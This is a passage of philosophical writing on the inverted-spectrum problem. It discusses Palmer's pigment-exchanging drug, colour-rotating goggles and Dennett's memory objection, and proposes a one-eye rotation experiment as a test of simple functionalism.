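Palmer imagines a drug that exchanges the pigments in a person's L and M cones. Someone who took it would presumably report that blood looked green and grass red. If it had the same effect on everyone, and biologists then found people whose pigments were naturally exchanged, we could infer that their reds and greens were reversed. You could learn how the world looks to them by taking the drug yourself. The inference assumes that experience depends on biology alone, and that the biologists haven't missed any relevant difference between the two groups. Palmer thinks there is almost no chance of meeting these conditions in practice.

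Rotating goggles could do something similar for a single person if he wore them for long enough, but he would have to remember how tomatoes used to look. If he said after a year that they looked red again, either their appearance had changed back or his memory of red had faded. Daniel Dennett has long made this objection to Block's story, and JK's two moments of panic show that the problem also arises in practice.

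A better design would rotate the colours for one eye only. The person would use his eyes alternately, so the ordinary eye would give him a standard that didn't depend on memory. Every few weeks he would look at a tomato with the rotated eye, then adjust a coloured patch seen with the other eye until the two looked the same. If he made the patch blue, that would mean the rotation had lasted, and if he made it red, that his colour experience had adapted. RG's results suggest that a brain can keep two sets of colour habits at once, since he saw stable colours both with and without the goggles.

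If the man still set the patch to blue after he had stopped translating, had regained his appetite for spinach and could name colours instantly with either eye, this would count against the simplest kind of functionalism, because tomatoes would play their usual part in his life whichever eye he used and still look different through each. A subtler functionalist could reply that setting the patch to blue is itself a functional difference.
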